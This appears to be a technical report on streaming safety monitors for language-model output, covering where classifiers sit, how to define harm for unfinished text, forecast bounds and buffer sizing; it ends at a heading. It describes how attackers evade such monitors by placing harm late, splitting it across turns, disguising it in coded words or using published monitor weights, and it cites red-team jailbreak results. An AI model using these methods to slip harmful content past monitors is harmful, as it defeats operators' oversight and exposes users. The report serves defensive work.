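# How streaming safety monitors miss harmful content spread across a response, and how to defend against it

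## What a monitor sees while a response is being written

A streaming safety monitor is a program that reads a large language model's output as the model produces it and can cut the output off if it appears to break a content policy. Companies that run chat assistants use these monitors because training a model to decline harmful requests does not always work. The monitor is usually a smaller language model trained as a classifier, which takes in text and returns a number.

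Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads the request and produces one token, adds that token to what it has read, and produces the next, until it emits a marker that ends the response. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) represents the response as a sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ in which each token tᵢ depends on the request and the tokens before it. The part of the response written so far is the prefix. A monitor that works during the writing can read the prefix but not the rest of the response, which does not exist yet.

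Whether the user also sees the prefix depends on how the service delivers text. OpenAI's guide *Streaming API responses* explains that the company's API by default generates the whole output before sending it. With streaming turned on, an application can display the beginning while the model generates the rest, so the user doesn't have to wait for the full response. The guide warns that streaming makes moderation harder because partial text may be more difficult to evaluate.

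### Where a classifier can sit

The earliest place to filter is the request. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter in the Azure OpenAI service classifies a request as harmful, the user gets an error instead of a response. This takes little compute, and no harmful text reaches the user. But a request is only a rough guide to what the model will write. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 requests to seven openly available models and had another language model label the 41,944 responses. The source datasets marked 53% of the requests as malicious, but only 8.5% of the requests drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Request labels and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, hardly better than chance. Some of the disagreement arises because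 two of the source datasets call a request malicious if it tries to override the model's instructions, even if it doesn't ask for anything harmful. But the failures also varied by model. Of the 509 requests that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 did so from all seven, and a filter that reads only the request cannot determine which models will respond harmfully.

A classifier can instead wait for the finished response, which gives it the complete text. Li and colleagues describe the choice this leaves the operator. Either harmful text reaches the user before the service withdraws it, or every user waits until the check is done. With streaming off, Microsoft's filter makes users wait, and normally returns no content if the response fails. With streaming on, a check of the finished response becomes an offline audit, meaning a check made after a response or conversation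 has been finished and delivered. The moderation scores that OpenAI offers alongside a response also arrive only once the full output exists.

The streaming gate sits between these positions. It is a monitor that scores a response as the model writes it and can stop it before it ends. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. At every token, their classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the stream when this score passes a threshold that the operator set in advance. An application built on Claude can encounter such a stop, in which case the response comes back with "refusal" as its stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Other gates check less often. The one in *SentGuard* (2026) judges completed sentences, on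 the grounds that sentence fragments make for unstable decisions, and the monitor that Mishra and colleagues outline runs at only a few checkpoints.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) observes that many operators use a single classifier for requests and responses. The two tasks differ because a request is complete when the classifier receives it, while a response is still being written.

| | Request filter | Streaming gate | Offline audit |
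|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The request | The prefix, and the request too if the design includes it | The whole response, or the whole conversation |
| When it acts | Before the first token | During the writing | After delivery |
| What it can still prevent | The entire response | Any text the service has not yet released | Later responses, but nothing in this one |
| What it lacks | Everything the model will write | The ending | Time |

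How much a monitor can prevent also depends on whether the text is held until the check finishes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options on Amazon's cloud service. In the default mode, the service holds each chunk of text until it has been checked. In the other mode, it sends chunks at once, checks them in the background, and blocks only what comes after a bad chunk. A response may also go unfiltered without the user noticing. If Microsoft's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes, and the only sign is an error message in the returned data. Anyone evaluating such a system should ask what happens to the stream when the monitor fails.

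### Two errors that streaming adds

The rest of this report uses an invented example. An assistant in an office building has access to the code for a side door, 4719, but a policy forbids it to reveal the code. Giving out all four digits breaks the policy, even though no single digit reveals the code.

Suppose the assistant has written "The code for the side door is". The next words may be "something I can't share", or they may be the digits. Any classifier can flag a safe text or miss a harmful one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that a gate can also stop a response that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harm. If the gate stops the response at "is", it may cut off a refusal. If it waits for the last digit and the service has already displayed each one, it correctly flags the response, but the user has the code. The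 exposure is the amount of harmful text that reaches the user before the gate stops the response.

Moving the threshold makes one of these errors less common and the other more common, but the operator cannot undo either once it happens. A service may delete harmful text from the screen after the user has already read it. When a response is stopped prematurely, the user does not see the rest, so the system in effect treats it as harmful, as Sharma and colleagues note. The conversation itself doesn't show whether it would have been. A gate also has many more chances to err than a classifier that judges each response once. In the setting that *Kelp* (2025) addresses, a single flagged token is enough to reject a whole response, which may be hundreds of tokens long.

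Errors in the software around the classifier can also expose harmful content. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, one participant appeared to have found a general way past the safeguards. On investigation, the classifier turned out to have flagged the content, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, far more than it takes to reveal a door code.

### Three ways to spread the code

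The assistant might begin with several paragraphs on the history of locks and give the code at the end. This is a late-onset response, a harmful response that opens with a harmless passage. Its onset is the first point at which the response, read from the beginning, breaks the policy, which in this case is the 9. The text before the onset contains nothing for the gate to flag. The gate fails if it stops checking before the onset, or if it learned in training to predict that a response with a harmless opening will stay harmless. An offline audit has a much easier task because it covers the whole response, but it runs too late to keep the code from the user.

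Harmful content split across turns is harder to catch, because reading a response to the end does not help. If the assistant gives one digit in each of four replies, each reply is complete and harmless on its own. A gate that reads only the current response never has more than one digit to check, and neither does an offline audit that takes responses one at a time. Only a monitor that also reads the earlier turns can put the four digits together.

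In the third case, the reply contains no digits, only ordinary words, some of which the request has given a private meaning. Read without the request, the reply looks harmless from the first token to the last, so the gate would miss the harm even if it waited for the whole reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report finding this weakness when they tested Anthropic's earlier safeguards, in which one classifier read the request and a separate one read the response. They also found attackers scattering a forbidden request among harmless segments of a longer text, so that no single passage looked dangerous to the request classifier. Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the request.

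An attacker may combine these forms. For example, a disguised code can come both late and in instalments. Distinguishing the forms is still useful because the monitor also has to read something different for each: a later part of the same response, the earlier turns, or the request.

### Attackers and accidents

An attacker who deliberately spreads harmful content across a response is in a fairly strong position, because they choose the request, see the output and where it stopped, and may be able to try again with a different request. They usually can't see the monitor's score or threshold. But if the developers have published the monitor's weights, as Lenin and colleagues have done with HaloGuard 2.0, an attacker can run a private copy and read the scores directly. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how their design works could exploit it by placing the harmful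 content after a checkpoint or behind a harmless introduction.

The best evidence of what persistent attackers can achieve comes from red-teaming, in which an organisation invites people to attack its own system. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten target questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model, although participants did extract some harmful information. The prototype also refused a great many legitimate requests, so this result is weak evidence about a system practical enough for everyday use. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries against a later system with the same two-classifier design, or about one in 53,000. An attack was high-risk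 if it produced harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions. The low rate per query offers little reassurance, because an attacker who succeeds once can use the same method on the next question. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find.

Disguising an answer also creates a problem for the attacker, because it often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions under two attacks that combined scattering with disguised output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The gap between the two figures is worrying because it suggests that somebody may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

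Many responses turn harmful with no attacker involved. For example, a visitor asks how to get a parcel to the third floor, and the assistant, trying to be thorough, gives directions to the lift and ends with the door code. In a more serious example from Lenin and colleagues, a user asks a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, and after several paragraphs the answer drifts into how to make it. They also mention conversations that escalate slowly and role-play that drifts. Documents and web pages that an assistant reads for the user are a mixed case, because they can contain instructions from a third party.

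It is hard to say how often harmful responses come from harmless requests. In Li and colleagues' dataset, 160 harmful responses came from harmless requests and 12,677 from harmful ones. But the researchers deliberately sought harmful responses, and generated many with a model whose safety training had been removed, so the proportion is not a reliable guide to ordinary traffic.

When a response turns harmful late by accident, a request filter has nothing to catch, but the harm isn't disguised, so a gate that keeps reading has a fair chance of catching it. Future accidents will probably resemble past ones, so testers can reasonably use a sample of past responses as a guide to them. Attackers adapt, so good results on past attacks may be a poor guide to how a gate will handle the next one.

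### How to read the figures

Most published results on monitors use the same few measures. A false alarm is a stop or flag on a response that breaks no policy, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that get one. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the monitor catches. Precision is the share of its stops and flags that are correct. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and Mishra and colleagues prefer it because only 3.66% of their responses are harmful.

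That last percentage has a large effect on precision. Across six English test sets with 12,347 responses, nearly half of them harmful, HaloGuard 2.0 has a recall of 80.5%, a false-alarm rate of 14.3% and a precision of 84.1%. If only 3.66% of responses were harmful, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 18%, and more than four in five of the responses it stopped would be safe. This probably overstates the problem, since these test sets contain many safe responses that resemble harmful ones, and everyday traffic contains few. Still, it shows why operators of large services aim for far lower false-alarm rates. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

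None of these measures reflects when the gate fires. A gate that fires on the last digit of the door code gets the same recall and F1 as one that fires before the first digit. Lenin and colleagues therefore test timing separately, on responses in which they know where the harm begins.

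## Define harm for an unfinished response

A gate that can stop a response at any token needs a definition of harm that works for unfinished text. Content policies rarely supply one, because people write them for finished text. The simplest fix is to apply the policy to the prefix as if it were the whole response, and to stop as soon as the prefix fails. But this can stop responses that would have been acceptable once complete, because later words can change what earlier words mean.

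Suppose the policy on the door code forbids giving out a working code but allows the assistant to mention an old one. The assistant writes "The code is 471", which is harmless. It then adds the last digit, 9, and a response that ended there would break the policy. The next words are "but it expired in March", which make the response harmless again. Harmfulness can therefore rise or fall as the response grows, so it is not monotone in the prefix.

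The same thing happens in more serious cases. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes gates that cut a response off at the word "overdose" even when the passage is about preventing overdoses.

A later remark does not always remove the harm. If the assistant gives the code and then apologises, the reader still has a working code. Lenin and colleagues treat opening remarks the same way. They count a response that refuses and then gives a procedure as unsafe, and they place its onset where the procedure starts. The remark about March is different because, if true, it changes what the reader has learned. If the assistant is wrong and 4719 still opens the door, a monitor that reads only the text cannot detect the error.

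### Three quantities

Much confusion about streaming monitors comes from using "harmful" for three different quantities. Let n be the number of tokens in the finished response, and t the number written so far.

- h(t) is 1 if the first t tokens, read as a complete response, break the policy, and 0 otherwise.
- L(t) is the largest value that h has taken up to t, so L(t) = max(h(1), …, h(t)). It becomes 1 at the onset and stays there, which makes it a latched verdict.
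- q(t) is the probability, given the request and the first t tokens, that the finished response will be harmful, so q(t) = P(h(n) = 1 | request, first t tokens).

The table tracks all three through the door code example, using invented probabilities. After the opening words, the assistant gives the digits in 10% of cases and otherwise refuses. Once it starts on the digits, it always gives all four. It then adds the remark about March in 10% of cases, and otherwise the response ends.

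| Text so far | h | L | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code for the side door is | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The code for the side door is 471 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The code for the side door is 4719 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The code for the side door is 4719, but it expired in March | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At 471, h is still 0 but q has reached 0.9, so a gate that uses q could stop the response before the breach. At 4719, h is 1 but q remains 0.9, because the ending may still make the response harmless. In the last row, h and q have returned to 0, and only L records that the user saw what looked like a working code.

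The value of h also depends on which point the policy defines as the breach. Three digits leave only ten codes to try, so an operator might reasonably put the breach at the third digit. If the policy defines the wrong point, no choice among h, L and q can correct the error.

Published monitors estimate different quantities, and their descriptions don't always make clear which one. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic estimates q, the chance that the complete response will be harmful. Lenin and colleagues' score is closer to an estimate of L, because they label every training token from the onset onward as unsafe. However, they describe it as the probability that the response so far is unsafe, which sounds like h.

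### A rule about stopping

L is the only one of the three that is monotone, because a maximum cannot fall when more terms are added. *Kelp* uses a gate that halts all further output once the model has produced harmful content, and argues that harmfulness under this stop-if-harmful policy should be "prefix-monotone in expectation". That is, if an earlier prefix is unsafe, later tokens should not turn the assessment back to safe "for the purposes of triggering".

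That last phrase limits the argument to the decision to stop. Once the gate has stopped the response at the 9, the user will never see the remark about March, so even a reversible verdict would have no later text to reverse it. This doesn't mean that the meaning of a text can only become more harmful as it continues. The words "in expectation" are also weaker than necessary, since L never falls, whatever comes next. The claim is false for h even on average, because in the table h is 1 after the last digit and averages 0.9 at the end of the response.

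Latching also has a practical benefit. *Kelp* observes that harm in the output of safety-trained models can be brief and occur mid-response, and that safe closing remarks often dominate what a classifier picks up from the last token. If the assistant gives the code and then wishes the visitor a pleasant day, the true h stays at 1, but a classifier's estimate of it may fall back towards 0. A latch prevents this, although it also makes a single mistaken high score permanent.

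The two definitions can conflict when the training data have only one label per response. *Kelp* combines such labels with a loss function that penalises falls in the predicted risk. A label on the finished response records h(n), which is "harmless" for the response about the expired code, even though L has been 1 since the last digit. The conflict is easy to overlook because the definitions probably agree on most responses. They disagree on corrections, warnings that quote what they warn against, and other responses in which later text makes earlier text harmless.

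### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Computer scientists studied such rules long before there were language models, in order to reason about programs that run and may misbehave. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent the execution of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property, in their sense, requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every sequence σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ that no continuation β can bring back into P:

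σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

*Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls such a beginning a bad prefix. The bad thing must therefore happen at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can remedy it. Alpern and Schneider contrast safety properties with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as a program terminating. No finite beginning can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

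"The user never sees all four digits" is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefixes end at the last digit. "The finished response gives no working code" is not a safety property if a response can end at any point. A response that ends after "The code is 4719" violates it, but those words aren't a bad prefix, because adding a few more can make the response satisfy the property.

The difference determines what a gate can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that watches a system's steps and stops it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. The reasoning fits the door code closely. Suppose a short run breaks the rule, but a longer run that begins the same way does not. The monitor cannot see future steps, and the system may halt before the longer run is complete, so the monitor has to block both. In Basin's (2012)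 summary, no prefix of a run that satisfies an enforceable policy contains anything bad.

A streamed response may also end before it reaches the text that would make the earlier part harmless. The model may reach its length limit, the connection may drop, or the user may stop reading and act on what they have. Replacing h with L solves this by turning a policy on finished text into a safety property, which a gate can enforce.

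Schneider points out that replacing a policy with a stricter one still enforces the original, but may rule out runs that did nothing wrong and, in the extreme case, rules out every run. For example, a gate that uses L stops the response about the expired code. This is a false alarm if the policy concerns the finished text, but correct if the policy concerns what the user sees at any moment.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor can block a step before the system takes it. For a gate, that step is the release of text to the user, so the result applies only if the service checks each token before displaying it. Schneider gives the example of a policy that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. No monitor has the control needed to enforce this policy, because stopping the program does not stop the clock.

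Even a monitor with full control can't enforce some policies. Schneider explains that whether information flows from a secret to an output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. If a response disguises the code as four ordinary words, those words reveal the code only if a different code would have produced different words, and a monitor can't determine that from a single response. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents such flows, but it will also stop some responses that reveal nothing.

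### When a monitor can be exact

A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can also work out whether a given prefix is bad. The preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) sets out when this is possible. It calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine in finite time, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks all the forbidden ones must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

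Their theorem about monitors concerns sequences of actions. Every extension of a forbidden sequence must also be forbidden, so a violation cannot be undone, just as with L. An exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable.

The monitor's task depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose the assistant can operate the locks, and the policy forbids it to open the side door. The violation is a single action, so a monitor that sees every command and can block any of them only has to compare the next command with a list of forbidden ones. This check is exact, even though no algorithm can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever issue a forbidden command.

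Suppose the violation is delivering a string that the assistant built through many ordinary actions, such as writing one character at a time. Before delivery, the monitor has to determine whether the policy forbids the whole string. The sequence "write w, then deliver it" is forbidden exactly when w is forbidden, so a procedure that could decide all such sequences could also decide all strings. If no such procedure exists for strings, no monitor can be exact, even if it watches every step of the assembly. A service that displays tokens as they arrive in effect delivers a slightly longer string each time, so its gate has to make this decision at every token.

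This result has limited implications for a real gate. A ban on the digits 4719 in a row is decidable, and a simple program can enforce it exactly, but that program would miss the code written out in words. The operator wants no reader to learn the code, and whether a response meets that policy depends on the reader. Amer and colleagues prove that such policies are undecidable, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any program encoded in the message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

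Real responses also have a maximum length, so the set of forbidden responses is finite and an exact guard exists in principle. If the policy is undecidable, however, no algorithm can construct that guard from the length limit. The theorem also doesn't imply any minimum error rate in ordinary use, so it doesn't justify a monitor that misses a third of harmful responses.

A low average error rate does not protect against attackers either. Suppose a share α of uses comes from attackers, who get a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, however well the guard does on average. When X is defined by its meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate under a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. Their analysis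 leaves out attacks that combine several permitted outputs, such as extracting a code one digit per reply.

### What a forecast guarantees

Whereas L changes only at the breach, q can rise earlier and let the gate stop in time. It also has a property that makes its false alarms easy to bound. Suppose the forecast is correct, in the sense that the response really does continue with the probabilities that the forecast assumes. Then the average of the next value of q, taken over all possible next tokens, equals its current value:

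E[q(t+1) | request, first t tokens] = q(t)

A process with this property is a martingale. In the table, q is 0.09 after the opening words because the assistant goes on to write digits 10% of the time, which raises q to 0.9, and refuses the other 90% of the time, which lowers q to 0. If the average next value were higher than the current value, the current forecast would be too low.

Ville's inequality limits how often a martingale that is never negative can reach a high value. For any threshold c,

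P(q(t) ≥ c for some t) ≤ q(0)/c

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates this with a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most 50%. If we halt each response when q first reaches c and let the others run to the end, the average of q at the stopping points is still q(0), because q has no drift. Each response that reached c contributes at least c to this average, so the share of such responses is at most q(0)/c. If q(0) is 0.002 and the threshold c is 0.5, at most 0.4% of responses ever reach it, however long they are.

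The bound on false alarms is tighter. Out of 100,000 responses with these values, about 200 will be harmful and at most about 400 will reach the threshold. All the harmful ones reach it, because q equals 1 once a harmful response is complete. So at most about 200 of the 99,800 harmless responses, or 0.2%, can reach it too. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form. Its method uses V = 1 − q, the probability that the finished response will be safe, to rule out risky next tokens instead of stopping the response. With the same numbers, the paper's bound on the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is also 0.2%.

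These bounds don't limit how much harmful text reaches the user, because a martingale can stay flat for a long time and then jump. Suppose the assistant writes a long history of locks that could reveal the code only in its last sentence. Nothing before that sentence changes the odds, so even a perfect forecast stays at 0.002 until the sentence begins. In a late-onset response like this, q may rise only a token or two before the breach, or at the breach itself.

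The bounds also fail against an attacker, who can choose a request that makes the continuations depart from the distribution the forecast assumes. An essay on locks might end with the code once in 500 times for ordinary visitors, but nearly every time for an attacker. The score would still start at 0.002 for the attacker's request, but nearly every response would cross 0.5, most of them only when the digits appear. A forecast that took full account of the attacker's request would start close to 1. Ville's inequality would then hold, but it would be useless because q(0)/c would be greater than 1.

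Even in ordinary traffic, a gate has only an estimate of q. Einbinder and colleagues warn that a learned estimate may not be a martingale, in which case the proof no longer applies, so they set a new threshold using held-out safe responses. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) includes a related caution about deciding when a model has reasoned long enough. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that a signal crosses its threshold when there is no real trend, but not the chance that stopping early gives a wrong answer. A gate has the same problem if its score tracks something other than harm, such as alarming vocabulary.

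### Which quantity to use

The right quantity depends on what the policy protects. For a secret such as the door code, the harm occurs when the user reads it, so the gate should use L. If the assistant is drafting a notice that nobody will read until it is complete and checked, h(n) is the better choice because the finished text is what matters. A forecast is useful when users see text immediately and even a short harmful passage is unacceptable.

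The forecast also needs to change when the gate protects a secret. As defined above, q is the chance that the finished text will be harmful, so it falls to 0 when the assistant adds that the code expired. The gate should instead use the chance that L(n) will be 1, meaning that the response breaks the policy at some point. This chance is also a martingale if the forecast is correct, and it stays at 1 after the last digit of the code.

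| What the policy protects | Suitable quantity | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees at any moment | L | With h, the verdict can return to "safe" after the user has seen the harm |
| The finished text | h(n) | With L, the monitor rejects texts that correct themselves |
| A user who receives text immediately, when any exposure is too much | A forecast of L, or q if only the finished text matters | With h or L, the verdicts are correct but come after the exposure |

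Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that judging a fragment as if it were complete can greatly increase the blocking of harmless material. They tested Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a small openly available gate, on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests to GPT-4o. It blocked harmless material 28.37% of the time on average. In their own system, when the first model flags text, a second model predicts the rest of the response and reasons about the whole. The system blocks only if both models classify the text as unsafe. It blocked harmless material 7.20% of the time, compared with 28.71% without the second model. Adding the second model raised the average success rate of four attacks only slightly, from 12.03% to 12.51%.

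This is decent evidence that many of the false alarms came from missing context. It isn't conclusive, because a second check that can only cancel flags will reduce false alarms whatever it is based on. A classifier of the same size and family that read complete responses still blocked 17.09%, so missing endings can't explain all of the false alarms.

An operator can look for such mismatches by letting stopped test responses run to the end, out of users' sight, and marking where each breach occurs. If the text before the stop contains a breach that the ending corrects, the gate follows L while the test labels follow h(n), and training can't make them agree until the operator chooses one definition. If neither the stopped text nor the ending contains a breach, the gate misread the text or forecast wrongly. A stop that regularly comes some distance after the breach suggests a slow classifier,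 or a gate that stops only on proof of a breach when the policy requires a forecast.

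## Choose how much text to hold back

A gate can judge every prefix correctly and still let the user read the door code, because the classifier only returns a score, and other software controls when text reaches the screen. The release buffer is the text that the model has written but the service is still holding back for the gate to check.

Sending text later reduces exposure to harm when the scan works, but it does not by itself make the scan better at recognising harm. The two decisions are easily confused, as when AWS credits its blocking mode with "better accuracy" on the grounds that the service scans every chunk before sending it.

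### From one token to the whole response

*SentGuard* describes a monitor's timing as a schedule, the token positions γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_K at which the monitor checks a response of T tokens. A monitor that checks every token has the schedule 1, 2, …, T, and one that waits for the finished response has only T. Schedules that check after each sentence or fixed-size chunk lie in between.

The table compares four schedules for a hypothetical 160-token response from a model that generates 80 tokens a second. The service holds each piece of text until it passes its check. The waits exclude the time the check takes.

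| Release after each | Checks | Wait for the first text | What each check adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 160 | 0.01 s | A word or part of one |
| Clause or short sentence (10 tokens) | 16 | 0.13 s | Usually a complete thought |
| Chunk of 50 tokens | 4 | 0.63 s | A few sentences, the last often incomplete |
| Whole response | 1 | 2 s | Everything |

A check's context also depends on whether the classifier reads the whole prefix or only the newest piece. If it reads only the newest piece, and the code is split so that one piece ends in "47" and the next begins with "19", no check includes the full code. Rereading the prefix solves this but takes more computation. In the 10-token schedule, the 16 checks would read 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens to cover a 160-token response. A classifier that stores its intermediate results can avoid most of the rereading.

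### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

*SentGuard* uses the sentence schedule without making the model wait. The service buffers the model's first sentence and sends it to the guard with the request while the model writes the second. If the first sentence passes, the service displays it, and the guard checks the request and both sentences while the model writes the third. The displayed text therefore stays about one sentence behind the model. If the guard's risk estimate reaches a set threshold, the service withholds the newest sentence and can stop the response or replace the rest.

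These "sentences" are often shorter than real ones, because the software also splits text at commas. They average about 10 tokens. The software treats decimal points and the dots in web addresses as full stops, so a piece can end in the middle of a number. Code and tables may contain little punctuation, so a long stretch of text can build up before the next check.

The paper estimates the delay by replaying test responses that average 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with a check that takes 36 ms. If the model paused for every check, the response would finish 16 × 36 = 576 ms late. With the overlap, only the last check adds a delay, provided that the model takes longer than 36 ms to write each piece. At 160 tokens a second a piece takes 62.5 ms, so the response finishes 36 ms late, the same as with a single check at the end. At 320 tokens a second the model writes faster than the guard checks, and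 the paper puts the delay at 102.5 ms. (Its formula gives 107 ms.)

These figures come from simulated streams and use an average checking time. In a live service, checks may queue when many people use it at once, and one slow check delays all the text behind it. The figures also cover only when the response finishes. At the start, the user waits for the first piece and its check, which takes about 160 ms at 80 tokens a second.

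To train the guard, the researchers built a dataset called StreamSafe, with about 61,500 examples drawn from 8,900 conversations. They took some conversations from a public safety dataset. For the others, they generated potentially harmful requests and collected both safe and unsafe responses. In each unsafe response, they marked the first sentence that showed evidence of unsafe content. They labelled prefixes that end before this sentence as safe. They gave the unsafe label to the full response and to up to three prefixes that end at or just after the sentence. Once a prefix is unsafe, longer ones should also be unsafe, so the labels follow the latched verdict L.

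A third label, "uncertain", is for prefixes that show warning signs but don't contain enough evidence for a firm verdict. The main streaming tests count "uncertain" as a stop, so some of the gate's stops are based on predicted harm.

Across five test sets, the guard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two pieces of text. It also flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point, with rates from 4.49% to 15.20% depending on the set. Training on prefixes greatly improved early detection on WildGuardTest, one of the five sets, where the full system flagged 88.73% of unsafe responses within two pieces, compared with 61.27% for a version trained only on complete responses.

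However, the paper counts those two pieces from the start of the response, not from the onset. If the door code comes in the twentieth piece, a gate that fires there counts as slow, while one that fires in the second piece scores well even if it fired by chance. The high figure suggests that most of the harmful test responses turn harmful or show signs of harm early. An operator can learn little from it about exposure in late-onset responses.

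### The piece that completes the pattern

Holding text back achieves nothing if the service releases it before acting on the check. Suppose the assistant's output arrives as "The code is 47" and then "19". If the monitor forwards the second chunk before scanning the text, it will detect the code only after the user has all of it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, therefore has the monitor add each new chunk to the prefix, check the result, and only then either release the chunk or withhold it and end the response. The user still has "47", because the service can't recall a chunk it has already released.

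Frost's monitor looks for fixed patterns of characters and uses no learned classifier. The simplest way to run such a monitor is to rescan the whole prefix at every chunk, but with chunks of a fixed size, the work grows with the square of the response's length. Frost's version instead records how much of each pattern has matched so far. To be a valid replacement, it must make the same decision as the full scan at every chunk boundary, however the text is divided, because the software and network along the way can split the same response differently.

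Carrying over a fixed amount of text from one chunk to the next doesn't meet this requirement. Some patterns allow any number of characters between their opening and closing words, so the gap can be longer than any fixed overlap. The monitor would then have discarded the opening words by the time the closing words arrived.

Remembering every match permanently doesn't work either. Each of Frost's rules has two patterns and stops the response once the text contains both. Suppose a rule pairs "side door" with 4719 as a complete number, and one chunk ends with "parcel 4719" while the next begins "0 is at the side door". 4719 is a complete number at the end of the first chunk, but the next character makes it part of 47190. A monitor that had permanently recorded the match would stop this harmless response when it reached "side door". Frost's monitor treats a match at the very end of the text as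 provisional until the next character confirms it.

A monitor equivalent to the full scan can still give different verdicts when the same text is divided differently. If the assistant had mentioned the side door first, both monitors would stop the response at a chunk ending in "4719", but neither would stop it if the 0 had arrived in the same chunk. Frost's claim that the design makes upstream chunking irrelevant to the decision is therefore too strong for rules of this kind. An operator who needs the same verdict every time could wait for one more character before deciding.

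Frost proves the equivalence for a restricted pattern language and tests two implementations, in Python and TypeScript. The tests found no mismatches in 101,653 cases with the company's own rules or in 100,345 with a public substitute. For 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the monitor took a median of 30.2 ms, compared with 96.6 ms for repeated full scans. With 512-character chunks, the full scans were faster, at 12.4 ms compared with 29.4 ms, so rescanning may be better when chunks are large.

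Frost founded the company that uses the monitor, and no independent group had reproduced the results. The guarantee also covers only the listed patterns, so a paraphrase gets through. A learned classifier detects more harmful text but has no such guarantee, because its score can change with each added token. Its operator can still replay the same responses in different chunk sizes and compare where the gate stops them.

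### How large a buffer

The exposure depends on how much text the gate needs to recognise the harm, and on how much the model writes while the check is running. Let d be the number of tokens between the onset and the point at which the gate has read enough to fire, v the model's speed in tokens per second, s the lag of the check in seconds, and B the size of the buffer in tokens. Then

exposure = max(0, d + vs − B)

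Suppose the gate fires 15 tokens after the onset, the model writes 80 tokens a second, and the check lags by 0.25 seconds. The model writes 80 × 0.25 = 20 tokens during the lag, so without a buffer 15 + 20 = 35 tokens reach the user. A 40-token buffer holds back all 35. It delays the first token by 40/80 = 0.5 seconds, because that token appears only when the model has written 40 more, and the reader stays half a second behind the model throughout. At the end of the response, the service can release everything left in the buffer as soon as the last check passes.

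The margin here is only five tokens. If a busy period doubles the lag to 0.5 seconds, the model writes 40 tokens during the check. It has then written 55 tokens since the onset, and 15 of them get past the buffer. The same happens if the lag stays at 0.25 seconds but a faster model writes 160 tokens a second, so an operator who changes the model should recalculate the buffer.

This buffer releases one token for each new one, whether or not the check has finished. A service can instead hold each token until its own check passes, which removes the risk from slow checks. But the gate in the example can't fire until it has seen 15 tokens of harmful text, so it would pass the first tokens after the onset. To keep those tokens from reaching the user, the service also has to hold back the 15 most recent tokens that have passed.

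The value of d also varies between responses. With a lag of 20 tokens, the 40-token buffer covers responses where the gate recognises the harm within 20 tokens. If 15 tokens is an average, many responses may take longer, so the operator should size the buffer for the slow cases. Smoothing the scores over several tokens also increases d.

### When the harm is unrecognisable as it leaves the buffer

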